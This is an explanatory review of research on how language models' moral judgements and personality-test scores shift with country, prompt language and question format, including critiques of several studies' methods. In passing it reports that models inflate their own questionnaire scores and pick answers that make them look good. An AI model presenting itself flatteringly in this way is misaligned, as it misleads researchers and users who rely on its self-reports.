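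The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to give all countries roughly the same social mix. Bulgaria's low score therefore does not seem to be mainly the result of a population that is poorer or less educated than Sweden's. Country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variance in individual fit, depending on the model, which is at least about as much as 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined accounted for 28% to 43%. Most of the variation is thus between people who are alike on all of these measures, and comparing national averages cannot reveal it.

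For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation in answers to the 21 questions about personal values, which ask how much the respondent resembles a described person, than in answers to the other questions. A study mainly about gay rights and politics will therefore find larger national gaps than one about ambition or kindness.

### Asking in the local language

Asking a model in the local language might bring its answers closer to local opinion. Most Bulgarian text in the training data, for example, presumably comes from Bulgarians, who would also normally write to a model in Bulgarian. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took 13 acts that appear in both the WVS and its European counterpart, and used each country's survey wording. Where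 a country had several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews, so Switzerland's score is 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

The answers differed between languages, but they still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and western European countries. The researchers measured how far apart each pair of countries was across the 13 acts, once in the surveys and once in the model's answers. WEIRD countries were generally closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Within each of the two groups, countries were slightly farther apart in the model's answers, except for pairs that share a language.

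The method would produce that exception with any model. Mexico and Argentina get identical scores because all the interviews in both were in Spanish, and Egypt, Iraq and Morocco get identical scores because all of theirs were in Arabic. Shared languages may also explain why Spain and Mexico look too similar, but most pairs of Western and non-Western countries don't share a language, so the general homogenisation needs another explanation.

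It was stronger on some topics than others. The model almost always condemned bribery and fare-dodging, and did so more strictly than people do. On political violence, its answers were more permissive than people's and differed more between countries. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues also write that the model was stricter than non-Western populations on these three topics, which contradicts the clustering, since WEIRD populations are more permissive. They probably misread a sign, because for the death penalty and prostitution they take the same negative deviation to mean that the model was more permissive.

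GPT-4o mini might just be poor at many languages. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' opinions more closely. They used Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Each prompt asked the model to imagine surveying several people on a topic and to write down their replies. They then compared the share of these replies in favour with the share of real respondents in favour. The prompts never named a country, but a model that invents survey replies is partly estimating what other people think, so the results reflect both what it has learned about public opinion and its default answers.

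Gemma models with better language skills fitted better in all four languages. This was true of the OpenAI models only in English. In Danish and Portuguese they showed no significant relationship, and in Dutch the more skilled models fitted worse. The published version of the study adds OLMo models from the American institute AI2, and Rystrøm and colleagues report inconsistent results for these too. In Dutch, five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. In Danish, three of the six favoured American opinion, and in Portuguese none did.

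A model's consistency in repeating its own answers was a better predictor of its fit to a country's opinions than its language skill was. This is partly statistical, because noisy answers cannot correlate strongly with anything. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.4 with its own answers to reworded prompts, and two samples from the same country correlate at 0.8. Even if the model's underlying opinions matched the country's exactly, the expected correlation between them would be only about 0.57, the square root of 0.4 × 0.8. The best fit Rystrøm and colleagues found was about 0.4, so some of what looks like a cultural mismatch may be noise.

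The prompt language can also change the cultural context of a model's answers without changing its moral position. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, in six languages. The requests contained no cultural clues, but another model could still match most answers to a culture associated with the original language after they were translated into English. The Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew answers had more local context but were of lower quality.

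### Separating the question from the reasoning

When a model judges a Chinese dilemma differently from its English translation, the cause could lie in the Chinese text or in the language of the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict. An ordinary test changes both at once. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, change them separately:

1. They collected 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers decide whether the writer behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 Chinese dilemmas to the same form.
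2. They had language models translate each set into the other language.
3. They told the models to reason in English or in Chinese, whatever the language of the story. This gives four combinations.
4. For each combination, they recorded how often the model blamed the writer.

With invented figures, the share of writers blamed might look like this:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
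| English story | 44% | 36% |
| Chinese story | 42% | 33% |

An ordinary test would compare 44% with 33%, a gap of 11 points. The researchers measure the effect of the story's language by comparing the two rows within each column, where the gaps are 2 and 3 points, an average of 2.5. They measure the effect of the reasoning language by comparing the two columns within each row, where the gaps are 8 and 9 points, an average of 8.5. In this example, most of the difference comes from the reasoning language.

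The real results were less one-sided. Across nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, changing the reasoning language moved the share of writers blamed in the Reddit dilemmas by 7.2 points, while changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. The shifts varied a good deal between models. Claude's share moved by less than 3 points whichever language changed, while the share for Baidu's Ernie moved by more than 20 when the reasoning language changed.

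Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts flipped, and changing the reasoning language did not flip twice as many as changing the story's language. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes flipped similar numbers of verdicts in every model. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped more in four of the nine models. This count can differ from the change in the overall share of writers blamed because flips can cancel out. If translating the stories changes one writer's verdict from excused to blamed and another's from blamed to excused, the share stays the same. Changing the reasoning language moved verdicts more consistently in one direction, and verdicts were generally more lenient when the models reasoned in Chinese. The number of flips matters more to a user who wants to know whether a verdict depends on language.

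It is also unclear whether language itself causes the shift. One of the instructions reads "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns an identity as well as a language. Telling models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. Some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story, and when the researchers kept only the compliant models, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, so less deliberation might explain some of the leniency. Translation errors are a less likely cause because a rerun with Google Translate gave a similar result.

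The moral concerns that predicted blame in one combination of languages mostly predicted it in the others too, in nearly the same order of importance. So the evidence suggests that language changes how severely a model judges, and gives little support to the idea that the model switches to a Chinese morality when it writes Chinese.

### Do languages carry experience of institutions?

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) proposes a more specific reason why models' moral answers differ between languages. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may write about paying one as a necessity, and a model trained on their writing may judge it less harshly. Powdthavee tested six models in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers live with little corruption, to Bengali, whose speakers live with a lot. The models rated how acceptable various acts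 were on a scale from 1 to 5.

The prompts in a first study named the institutional problem outright, and none of the predicted effects appeared. Powdthavee suspected that phrases such as "informal payment to a government official" trigger a uniform trained response, so a second study added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear.

Its two main tests also missed statistical significance. Ratings differed somewhat more between languages in the unclear versions than in the explicit ones, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The other test was whether ratings differ more between languages whose speakers' institutions differ more. In the unclear versions the correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.21), and it rose to 0.52 (p = 0.03) only when Powdthavee left out Chinese after seeing the data. One reason to leave it out is that other research has found that models' answers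 in Mandarin resemble Western opinion more than Chinese opinion. But leaving out one of nine languages gives nine chances of a significant result, and Powdthavee treats this one as a hypothesis for further testing.

Two other comparisons did reach significance, but neither strongly supports the theory. The correlation with institutional differences was higher in the unclear versions than in the explicit ones (p = 0.036). Much of that contrast comes from a correlation of −0.28 in the explicit versions, which the theory does not predict. The calculation also treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, although they come from only nine languages. In the second comparison, ratings differed more between languages in the unclear versions than in everyday dilemmas about friends or fairness (p = 0.007). But models rated the acts in the everyday dilemmas as less acceptable on average, which may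 have left less room for languages to differ. The idea that models absorb experience of corruption through language is plausible, but these data don't establish it.

### Translating or adapting a dilemma

All such comparisons assume that a dilemma poses the same moral question in each language. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) disputes this for direct translations of English dilemmas. A story set at Thanksgiving or in a branch of Wendy's stays American when translated into Korean or Hindi. A Korean reader then has to judge foreigners in a foreign setting, so an unusual answer may be poor evidence of Korean norms.

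Their alternative is MCLASH, a set of 1,852 long dilemmas in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A language model rewrote the English originals for each culture, and native speakers then checked and corrected the new versions. In the Korean version, for example, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao. The team could drop situations that made no sense in a culture.

Adapting a dilemma to another culture, however, makes it harder to isolate the effect of language. If a model judges Amazon and Naver differently, the reason may be the language, or it may be that the two companies have different reputations and different power over their workers. Li and colleagues needed to isolate the effect of language, which direct translation does by keeping the facts the same, but an adapted dilemma is closer to what a Korean user might really ask. The official questionnaires that Vicario and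 colleagues used avoid some of this difficulty, since "divorce" needs no change of setting, but a short question also leaves out the circumstances that make a particular divorce right or wrong.

Each dilemma in MCLASH comes with descriptions of characters, and the model must say whether a given character would find the act acceptable. In one, an Oregon fire chief has let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they felled, and the question is whether punishing him is acceptable. The character values ethical conduct in public service but also forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". A model could get every Korean item right without knowing what Koreans think, because the test doesn't measure whether it knows or shares local opinion.

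Lee and colleagues had small models choose relevant ideas from a list of 37, drawn from moral philosophy and psychology, and reason from them in the user's language. After the models were trained on their own successful answers, their MCLASH scores rose by an average of 3.7 points out of 100. Different ideas helped in different languages, which the researchers interpret as a reflection of real cultures. For example, contractarianism helped in Korean and Chinese, which they connect to Confucian obligations. But contractarianism is a Western theory of morality as agreement, and with 37 ideas and six language options, it is not hard to find a cultural explanation for whichever ideas help most. Their main results also don't compare adapted dilemmas with direct translations of the same dilemmas, so we don't know how much adaptation changes a model's answers.

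### Should a model match local opinion?

Many of these studies call a close match with local opinion "alignment", which makes it sound like an aim, though in descriptive terms it is only a measurement. Vicario and colleagues, for instance, say that they test how closely the model's answers match survey answers, and do not treat the survey as the correct result. Lee and colleagues go further and hold that a model must consider the user's local values to reach a sound moral judgement. Survey data cannot settle that normative claim.

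Pourdavood writes that a universalist would want models to give the same guidance everywhere, so that every user gets advice based on equality and individual freedom. A pluralist would object that this treats one set of values as right for all societies and ignores the circumstances in which people have to act. Another concern is that a few companies choose the principles, and their moral outlook could gradually displace others if very many people take advice from their models.

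Matching local opinion is a problem because it makes the model side with the majority. Nearly all Indonesians call homosexuality morally wrong, but a young gay man in Jakarta who asks for advice is hardly helped by hearing it from a model as well. It is also unclear which majority should count. Wightman and colleagues found large differences by religion and income as well as by country, and a model that matched the Bulgarian average would still misrepresent many Bulgarians. Opinions also change. A model matched to Kenyan opinion on divorce in 2013 would have had to reverse its advice by 2025, even for a couple whose marriage was the same.

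Separating the moral position from the practical advice resolves some of the disagreement. In both Sweden and Egypt, a model could advise the parent whose son has come out to support him. In Egypt, it could also warn about the police, which relatives to tell and what the son posts online. This is much of what Pourdavood's pluralist asks for, which is help that fits people's actual circumstances without endorsing harmful practices. Yet Pourdavood's scores would show no adaptation, because they measure only the position on homosexuality. The finding that Claude's advice barely changes between countries is therefore weaker evidence of cultural insensitivity than it seems. To judge cultural sensitivity, someone would have to check whether the advice is safe and usable where the person lives.

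The separation does not help where the moral position is in dispute, as with abortion or a child's duty to obey. Li and colleagues leave the choice to designers and regulators, and note that some uses call for consistency and others for local adaptation. Pourdavood would like people from many more countries to help write the principles, and points out that an earlier experiment with public input drew on about 1,000 Americans. Wider participation would make the process fairer, but it would not make Indonesians and Swedes agree, and someone would still have to decide what the model tells the young man in Jakarta.

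## Personality tests across countries and languages

When a prompt names a country, language models can reproduce some known differences in personality between that country and others. But their answers vary far less than people's do, and changing the language of a questionnaire can shift a model's scores as much as changing the country does. A newer kind of test replaces the questionnaire's statements with everyday scenes set in the relevant country. Models' scores on this test are closer to human scores, possibly for reasons that have little to do with culture. The scores in these studies describe only a pattern of answers, not whether a model has personality traits or behaves as its scores suggest.

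### GPT-4 as an American and as a South Korean

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak ran the experiment in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2025) in August 2023. They told GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea, and gave them a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire in English or Korean. They ran each of the eight combinations of model, country and language 1,000 times, for a total of 8,000 simulated respondents. About a third of GPT-3.5's Korean replies were in the wrong format and its answers were inconsistent, so the main results come from the 4,000 runs of GPT-4.

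The questionnaire has two statements per trait, each rated from 1 to 7, so a trait score runs from 2 to 14. In the human studies that used it, South Koreans scored lower than Americans on all five traits (with neuroticism reversed and called emotional stability). GPT-4 playing a Korean in Korean also scored lower on all five than GPT-4 playing an American in English. These five matches are weaker evidence than they would normally be, because one statement in each pair is worded in the opposite direction and every average is above the midpoint of 8. A model that only gave more moderate answers as a Korean would get all five directions right without any information about particular traits.

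GPT-4's scores were also too high, by an average of 1.1 points for Americans and 1.7 for Koreans. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings inflated them, since high scores on these traits are flattering. The answers also varied too little, so repeated runs of one prompt are more like one person answering many times than a sample of different people. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, was 2.1 to 2.9 points among people and 0.7 to 1.6 for GPT-4, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to the maximum.

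The narrow spread of GPT-4's scores makes the usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, misleading, because d divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. On conscientiousness, real Americans and Koreans differ by 1.38 points, and d is 0.56. GPT-4's simulated Americans and Koreans differ by only 1.00 point, but d is 1.10. Across the five traits, GPT-4 exaggerated the national difference on four when it is measured by d, but understated it on four when it is measured in points.

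GPT-4 also answered as Americans in Korean and as Koreans in English, so the published averages show how much of each gap comes from the nationality in the prompt and how much from the language. The gaps below are in points, and a positive number means the Korean side scored lower. The last two columns add up to the GPT-4 gap.

| Trait | Human gap | GPT-4 gap | From naming Korea | From asking in Korean |
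|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.10 | −0.66 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

On agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, a simulated American also shows most of the "Korean" personality when the questionnaire is in Korean. On extraversion, naming Korea lowered the score by more than twice the human gap, but asking in Korean raised it, so the near-perfect match of 0.44 to 0.41 is partly luck.

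The human gaps have a similar weakness, because they compare Americans who answered in English with Koreans who answered in Korean, in separate studies. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) analysed people from 22 countries who had all taken a longer questionnaire in English. Koreans again scored lower than Americans on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. But the gap in openness was only 0.08, compared with about one standard deviation in the other data, and neuroticism hardly differed. Koreans who fill in a long English questionnaire are not typical Koreans, so these figures aren't reliable either. But if the human gap in openness depends this much on the questionnaire and the sample, it is hard to count GPT-4's failure to match its size as an error.

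Niszczota and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was repeating stereotypes, because research finds that national stereotypes seldom match measured personality. Their argument would be stronger if GPT-4 had got the sizes of the differences right. Since all five differences are in the same direction, even a crude stereotype of Koreans as reserved and restrained could produce most of them. GPT-4 may also have learned the result from psychology research, which has compared Americans and Koreans on these traits since at least 1997.

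### The language of the questionnaire

Other models' scores also change with the language. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 21 psychological questionnaires in eight languages to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The questionnaires produce 112 scores for traits, interests, thinking styles and so on. The researchers expressed each difference from English as a percentage of the maximum score, so 5% is a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They found differences of 5% to 20.2% for 43 of the 112 scores.

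Some of these differences look cultural. The largest was in Arabic, where the models tied self-worth much more closely to God's love. In Japanese they were 6.4% less optimistic than in English and 7.5% more afraid of failure. Other differences, such as the 8.2% rise in extraversion in Russian, have no obvious explanation. Xie and colleagues did not compare any of these scores with the answers of people who speak the languages, so the results show that language affects a model's scores but not that it makes the model more like speakers of that language. The researchers used Microsoft's translation software and checked a sample by hand, so translation could be responsible for some of the differences.

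A few striking differences are easy to find among 112 scores in seven languages. Xie and colleagues told the models to answer as someone taking a psychological test, because otherwise they often declined to answer. The instruction was meant to be neutral, but in English alone it changed 26 of the 112 scores by 4% or more.

People's personality results seem to vary less with language than models' do. The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* cites evidence that Filipino participants had similar personality profiles whether they answered in English or Filipino.

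In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (September 2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues compared the Chinese and English answers of nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. They told the models to answer as themselves and to reply "N/A" to any statement that has no stable equivalent for an AI. Each model answered seven questionnaires, 157 statements in total, five times in each language.

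When tested in Chinese, the models generally scored higher on extraversion and on the moral concerns of loyalty, authority and purity. They scored lower on fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. The moral scores fit a common picture of Chinese culture as more traditional, but they have at least two other possible explanations.

The models skipped different statements in the two languages, which can distort comparisons of their trait scores. After up to five attempts, 17.16% of the English statements and 9.48% of the Chinese ones still had no usable answer. For Kimi K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. Shao and colleagues calculated each trait score from whichever statements the model had answered. Suppose a model's answers to four agreeableness statements in Chinese are 5, 5, 4 and 2, an average of 4. If it gives the same first three answers in English but skips the last,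 its English average is 4.67, and it appears less agreeable in Chinese even though none of its answers changed. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing individual statements that a model had answered in both languages. Those differences were concentrated in a subset of the statements and varied between models.

The moral scores are also unstable. Two months later, Shao and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly reworded instruction. Answers to the moral questionnaire, which produces the loyalty, authority and purity scores, changed the most. The rewording may not be the cause, since the models may have been updated in between. Either way, a difference between languages on this questionnaire needs more support than one on a more stable test.

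Shao and colleagues compared the models' personality scores with those of 603,322 people who had taken the same questionnaire online. On every trait except extraversion, the models generally scored higher than people and their scores varied less. The researchers did not separate the Chinese respondents from the rest, so the comparison cannot show whether a model resembles Chinese people more closely when it answers in Chinese. Even with a separate Chinese sample, it would be unclear whether scores could be compared across cultures. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), this questionnaire has the expected five traits in Mandarin, but none of the studies reviewed tested its measurement invariance across cultures.

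A model's scores can also change for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) put a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music, such as jazz or reggae, before each question, or formatted the question as computer code. Both kinds of change significantly altered GPT-3.5's scores on most of the values they measured. GPT-3.5 is very old now, but the same check would be useful for any model. A difference between scores in English and Russian is evidence of a cultural influence only if it is larger or more systematic than the differences caused by unrelated changes like these.

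Language also seems to matter less in conversation than on questionnaires. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Japanese dialogues in which researchers gave the model a role, a style and sometimes a personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the dialogues on the Big Five, and its ratings were mostly similar in the two languages. The exceptions were particular combinations of these assignments, such as a neurotic salesperson with a rational style, who came across as calmer in Japanese.

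### Scenes from six countries

All of these questionnaires use the same statements everywhere. Dey and colleagues object that people in different cultures express a trait in different ways. Assertiveness, in their example, may reflect openness in the United States but seem disruptive in Japan. Their own test, CulturalPersonas, has 3,000 questions, 500 each for Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them in stages:

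1. The researchers collected 30 highly cited academic articles about each country.
2. A search program found relevant passages in the articles, and GPT-4o used them to write ten norms for the country.
3. GPT-4o wrote ten short scenes for each norm.
4. It wrote five questions about each scene, one for each of the Big Five traits.
5. It wrote five answers to each question, running from a high level of the trait to a low one.

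GPT-4o also checked its own scenes, questions and answers, and rewrote those that failed. Two students who had grown up in the country then reviewed the norms, along with 10 of the 100 scenes and 50 of the 500 questions. They agreed at least 90% of the time on whether a norm was representative. Dey and colleagues print a sample question for Saudi Arabia whose "norm" is a sentence about letting everyone sort out their own seats at dinner. The same sentence appears word for word as an answer to their sample question for India. This may be a mistake in the paper rather than the test, but a review of every question would catch this kind of error.

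The Brazilian football question shows how the test works. One of GPT-4o's norms for Brazil concerns the social role of football. In the scene it wrote, a player misses a critical shot in a local game in Rio and faces the reactions of teammates and the crowd. The agreeableness question asks how the player might regain the team's trust. The most agreeable answer is to acknowledge the mistake openly, and the least agreeable is to avoid eye contact and deflect responsibility.

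In the priming prompt, which comes before the question, the researchers ask the model to answer as a Brazilian who follows two named norms, taken from the same material as the scenes. In the multiple-choice version, they record the probability that the model assigns to each of the five answers. Suppose these are 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, from most to least agreeable. The researchers then draw 661 answers at random with these probabilities, to match the number of Brazilians in the human data. If the most agreeable answer scores 5 and the least agreeable scores 1, the draws will average about 4.2. The hundred agreeableness questions for Brazil give the model's scores, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far these are from the scores of the 661 Brazilians.

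Little in this question depends on Brazil. Owning up would still be the agreeable answer if the game were in Manchester, and a model could choose it without knowing anything about Brazilian football. Although the scene is local, an ordinary personality test could have ranked the answers the same way.

In the free-text version, the model writes one or two sentences of its own. A program converts this reply and the five prepared answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how similar the reply is to each answer. The researchers turn these similarities into probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 and again draw scores from them. To check the method, they had people rate 540 replies. The correlation between the human ratings and the method's scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.73, depending on the country.

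### Why the scores fit better

Dey and colleagues used the same priming prompt to test three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) on CulturalPersonas and five older tests. In every country, the models' average distance from the human scores was smaller on CulturalPersonas than on the older tests.

| Older test | Scoring of its answers | Reduction in distance, multiple choice | Reduction in distance, free text |
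|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | five levels | 12–26% | not tested |
| IPIP-120 | five levels | 16–25% | not tested |
| IPIP-300 | five levels | 15–28% | not tested |
| TRAIT | high or low | 17–34% | 5–17% |
| Big5Chat | high or low | 22–33% | 4–13% |

Dey and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded scenes bring out more human-like personalities, but they have no human answers to the scenes. The 661 Brazilians had instead answered IPIP-120, a list of 120 statements about themselves. The models fit the Brazilians less well when they answer those same statements than when they answer the CulturalPersonas questions, which the Brazilians never saw. The scenes may measure something that the statements don't. But if Brazilians took CulturalPersonas, their scores might differ from their IPIP-120 scores, and the models might fit the new scores less well than the old ones.

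The answer options alone could produce a closer fit, regardless of culture. Suppose 10% of people score 1 on a trait, 20% score 2, 40% score 3, 20% score 4 and 10% score 5. A model that answers at random on a test scored only as high (5) or low (1) will be at a distance of 1.2 from these people. If it chooses at random among five levels, the distance falls by two thirds, to 0.4, even though its answers are still random. This applies when the researchers compare single answers, as they seem to do for free text, and much less when they average many answers first. The real improvements are far smaller than in this example, but the pattern in the table is consistent with the options having some effect. The reduction in distance for multiple choice averages about 20% compared with the three tests with five levels, and 27% compared with the two scored only as high or low.

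The options in CulturalPersonas are also unusually mild. Dey and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make every answer respectful and viable, and not to show "obviously low or high levels" of the trait. In the South African sample question, even in the most neurotic answer, the student copes by breathing deeply and remembering that the stress will pass. Models tend to choose flattering answers on questionnaires, as GPT-4 did when it played Americans and Koreans. If no answer is unflattering, their choices may spread out more and look more human. That would improve the test, but it would work just as well with scenes without local detail. Dey and colleagues could remove the local detail and keep the five answers to see whether the detail or the mild answers explain the result.

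The breakdown by trait in the multiple-choice results also raises doubt. In all 30 combinations of country and older test, the improvements for openness and conscientiousness are each within 1.5 points of the average for the five traits. The improvements for the other three traits range from 0.2% to 87.7%. Nothing in the described method would make two traits so regular and the other three so erratic, so the breakdown needs checking before anyone relies on it.

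### What the prompt and the human data contribute

Dey and colleagues also ran the test with the same scenes but without the priming prompt. For Brazil, the average distance from the human scores rose by 31.2%, so adding the prompt reduces the distance by about 24%, roughly as much as replacing an older test with CulturalPersonas does in Brazil. The prompt helped on the older tests too, and it helped least for the United States, as expected if the models' default answers are already fairly American.

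This is good evidence that the prompt changes the answers in the right direction, but weaker evidence that the models know much about Brazil, because the prompt supplies the country and two of its norms. In another example, a model comments on a colleague's presentation. Without the prompt, it tells the colleague directly which section to move. After reading about Japan and its norms of harmony and group cohesion, it offers to discuss its feedback privately. A model could infer from the word "harmony" that it should give feedback privately, without any other information about Japan. To find out what the country's name adds, the researchers would have to test the norms without the name, the name without the norms, or Japanese norms paired with Brazil's name.

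*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) contains a clearer case of the same problem. The researchers adjusted the traits of simulated people from six nations using the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as deference to power. They then checked whether the differences between the simulated nations matched the directions Hofstede had published. Up to 75% of the differences matched. The researchers had built in these differences, so it is more surprising that at least a quarter did not match.

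The human data also limit what these scores can mean, because some samples are very small, such as the 98 Saudis, and the participants were self-selected. The data come from the psychologist John Johnson. Kajonius and Mac Giolla, who used a larger set of responses from Johnson's online survey, report that volunteers found the website through search engines or word of mouth, answered in English, and received feedback on their personality. Japanese participants in such data therefore chose to answer 120 statements about themselves in a foreign language. Kajonius and Mac Giolla think people high in openness were probably overrepresented.

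CulturalPersonas is entirely in English as well. Dey and colleagues chose this to keep the effect of language out of the results. The volunteers also answered in English. But the test doesn't show how the models would answer a Japanese user in Japanese, and the studies of questionnaire language suggest that their scores would change.

The national differences that models are supposed to reproduce may also be smaller than assumed. Across the 22 countries that Kajonius and Mac Giolla studied, country accounted for an average of only 1.8% of the variation in 30 narrower traits, and most countries' averages lay within half a standard deviation of each other. This is hard to reconcile with the Wasserstein distance of 0.85 that Dey and colleagues report between Americans and Brazilians on conscientiousness. A gap of 0.85 points would equal half a standard deviation only if the standard deviation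 were 1.7, close to the maximum of 2 possible on a 1-to-5 scale. Both figures could still be correct, because Brazil was not among the 22 countries and Wasserstein distance also counts differences in spread.

### Adaptation or stereotype?

Dey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their test, CulturalPersonas, with an example in which GPT-4o mini plays a Japanese person who has made a mistake at work and upset a colleague. The model apologises in general terms when given the wording of the older tests, but with CulturalPersonas it replies that it "would bow deeply and express regret", which the researchers call the most culturally appropriate response.

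People in Japan do bow when they apologise, so the reply contains correct information. Whether a deep bow suits this apology depends on details the scene leaves out, such as how serious the mistake was, which of the two people is senior, and whether they are in the same room. The researchers don't report that any Japanese person judged the reply's appropriateness. The people who rated free-text replies rated the level of a trait, such as agreeableness, which doesn't show whether a bow is appropriate. A better test would vary the circumstances to distinguish adaptation from stereotyping. A model that adapts might bow deeply to a client after losing an order but not to a friend at the next desk after a typing error, while a model applying a stereotype would bow every time.

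The replies for the other five countries contain almost nothing specific to those countries. The simulated American acknowledges the mistake and offers to fix it, the Indian apologises respectfully, and the South African takes responsibility and looks for a positive way forward. Few readers could match these replies to their countries without the labels. Japan may stand out because its best-known gesture of apology is easy to describe in a sentence.

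The evaluation itself sometimes relies on stereotypes. In a scene set in Brazil, the model notices a festival on the way to work, with a meeting in an hour. GPT-4o mini happily joins in while keeping an eye on the time, which Dey and colleagues describe as closer to Brazilian sociability. Llama 3 is tempted but hesitates because it has to prepare for the meeting. The researchers cite this as an example of its difficulty with extraversion in "expressive" nations, though many Brazilians would also prepare for the meeting.

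Other studies have found that models exaggerate differences between groups. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned 110 nationalities to four models and reports that they overgeneralised cultural norms when attributing emotions to people. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, measured exaggeration against human data. They had six models play an interviewer who had just decided to hire a candidate, and rate the candidate's personality knowing only the candidate's sex. In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women as more emotional than men by a Cohen's d of 2.04, compared with 0.41 in Koreans' ratings of themselves. In English, the model's figure was 1.49, compared with 0.98 in Americans' self-ratings. The model's gap was therefore larger in Korean than in English, the reverse of the human pattern.

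The fivefold exaggeration in Korean may be partly due to the use of d as the measure. If a model's repeated ratings of an imaginary candidate vary little, a modest gap in points becomes a large d, as happened with GPT-4's imaginary Koreans. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, did not exaggerate the gap in Korean. Its d was only 0.16, well below the human figure.

Dey and colleagues call their own evaluation static because it records one reply to one fixed scene and cannot show whether a model would keep up the same personality over time. The apology scene has the same limitation, since GPT-4o mini's score covers nothing after the bow. The upset colleague would normally reply, and the person apologising would then have to judge whether the matter was closed, whether to explain, and whether a second apology would only make things more awkward.

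## Do human questionnaires work on language models?

Comparing a model's personality scores with those of Brazilians or Koreans only makes sense if the questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists check assumptions like this before they trust a score, and researchers have now run many of the same checks on models, with mostly bad results. A model's score often depends on the format of the questions, and so far it has not predicted well what the model does in ordinary use.

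### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

A test is reliable if it gives consistent scores. Someone who takes an agreeableness test twice in a month, or takes a reworded version, should get similar scores both times. Psychologists also check internal consistency, which is whether people who agree with one statement about a trait tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to the statements are strongly correlated and near 0 when they are unrelated.

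A test is valid if its score measures what its designers intended. For instance, people who score high on loyalty in a moral questionnaire should be more reluctant than others to report a colleague. A test can be reliable without being valid. A model that answers 4 to every statement gets the same score every time, but the score contains no information about its morals.

Measurement invariance holds when people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. For example, the statement "I talk a lot" is meant to measure extraversion. If people in one country think it rude to talk a lot, they will rate the statement lower than equally extraverted people elsewhere, and the country will look more introverted than it is. Comparisons between people and models also require measurement invariance. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language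 Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) mentions the statement "I like to go to parties", which presupposes a body and a social life.

### Answers that change with the format

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews the first warnings about giving human questionnaires to language models, which came from tests of models now long out of use. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues found that models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, and that their answers did not fall into the five groups expected of a Big Five test. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that answers changed with wording and option order, and Salecha and colleagues found that models, especially the more capable ones, gave answers that made them look good.

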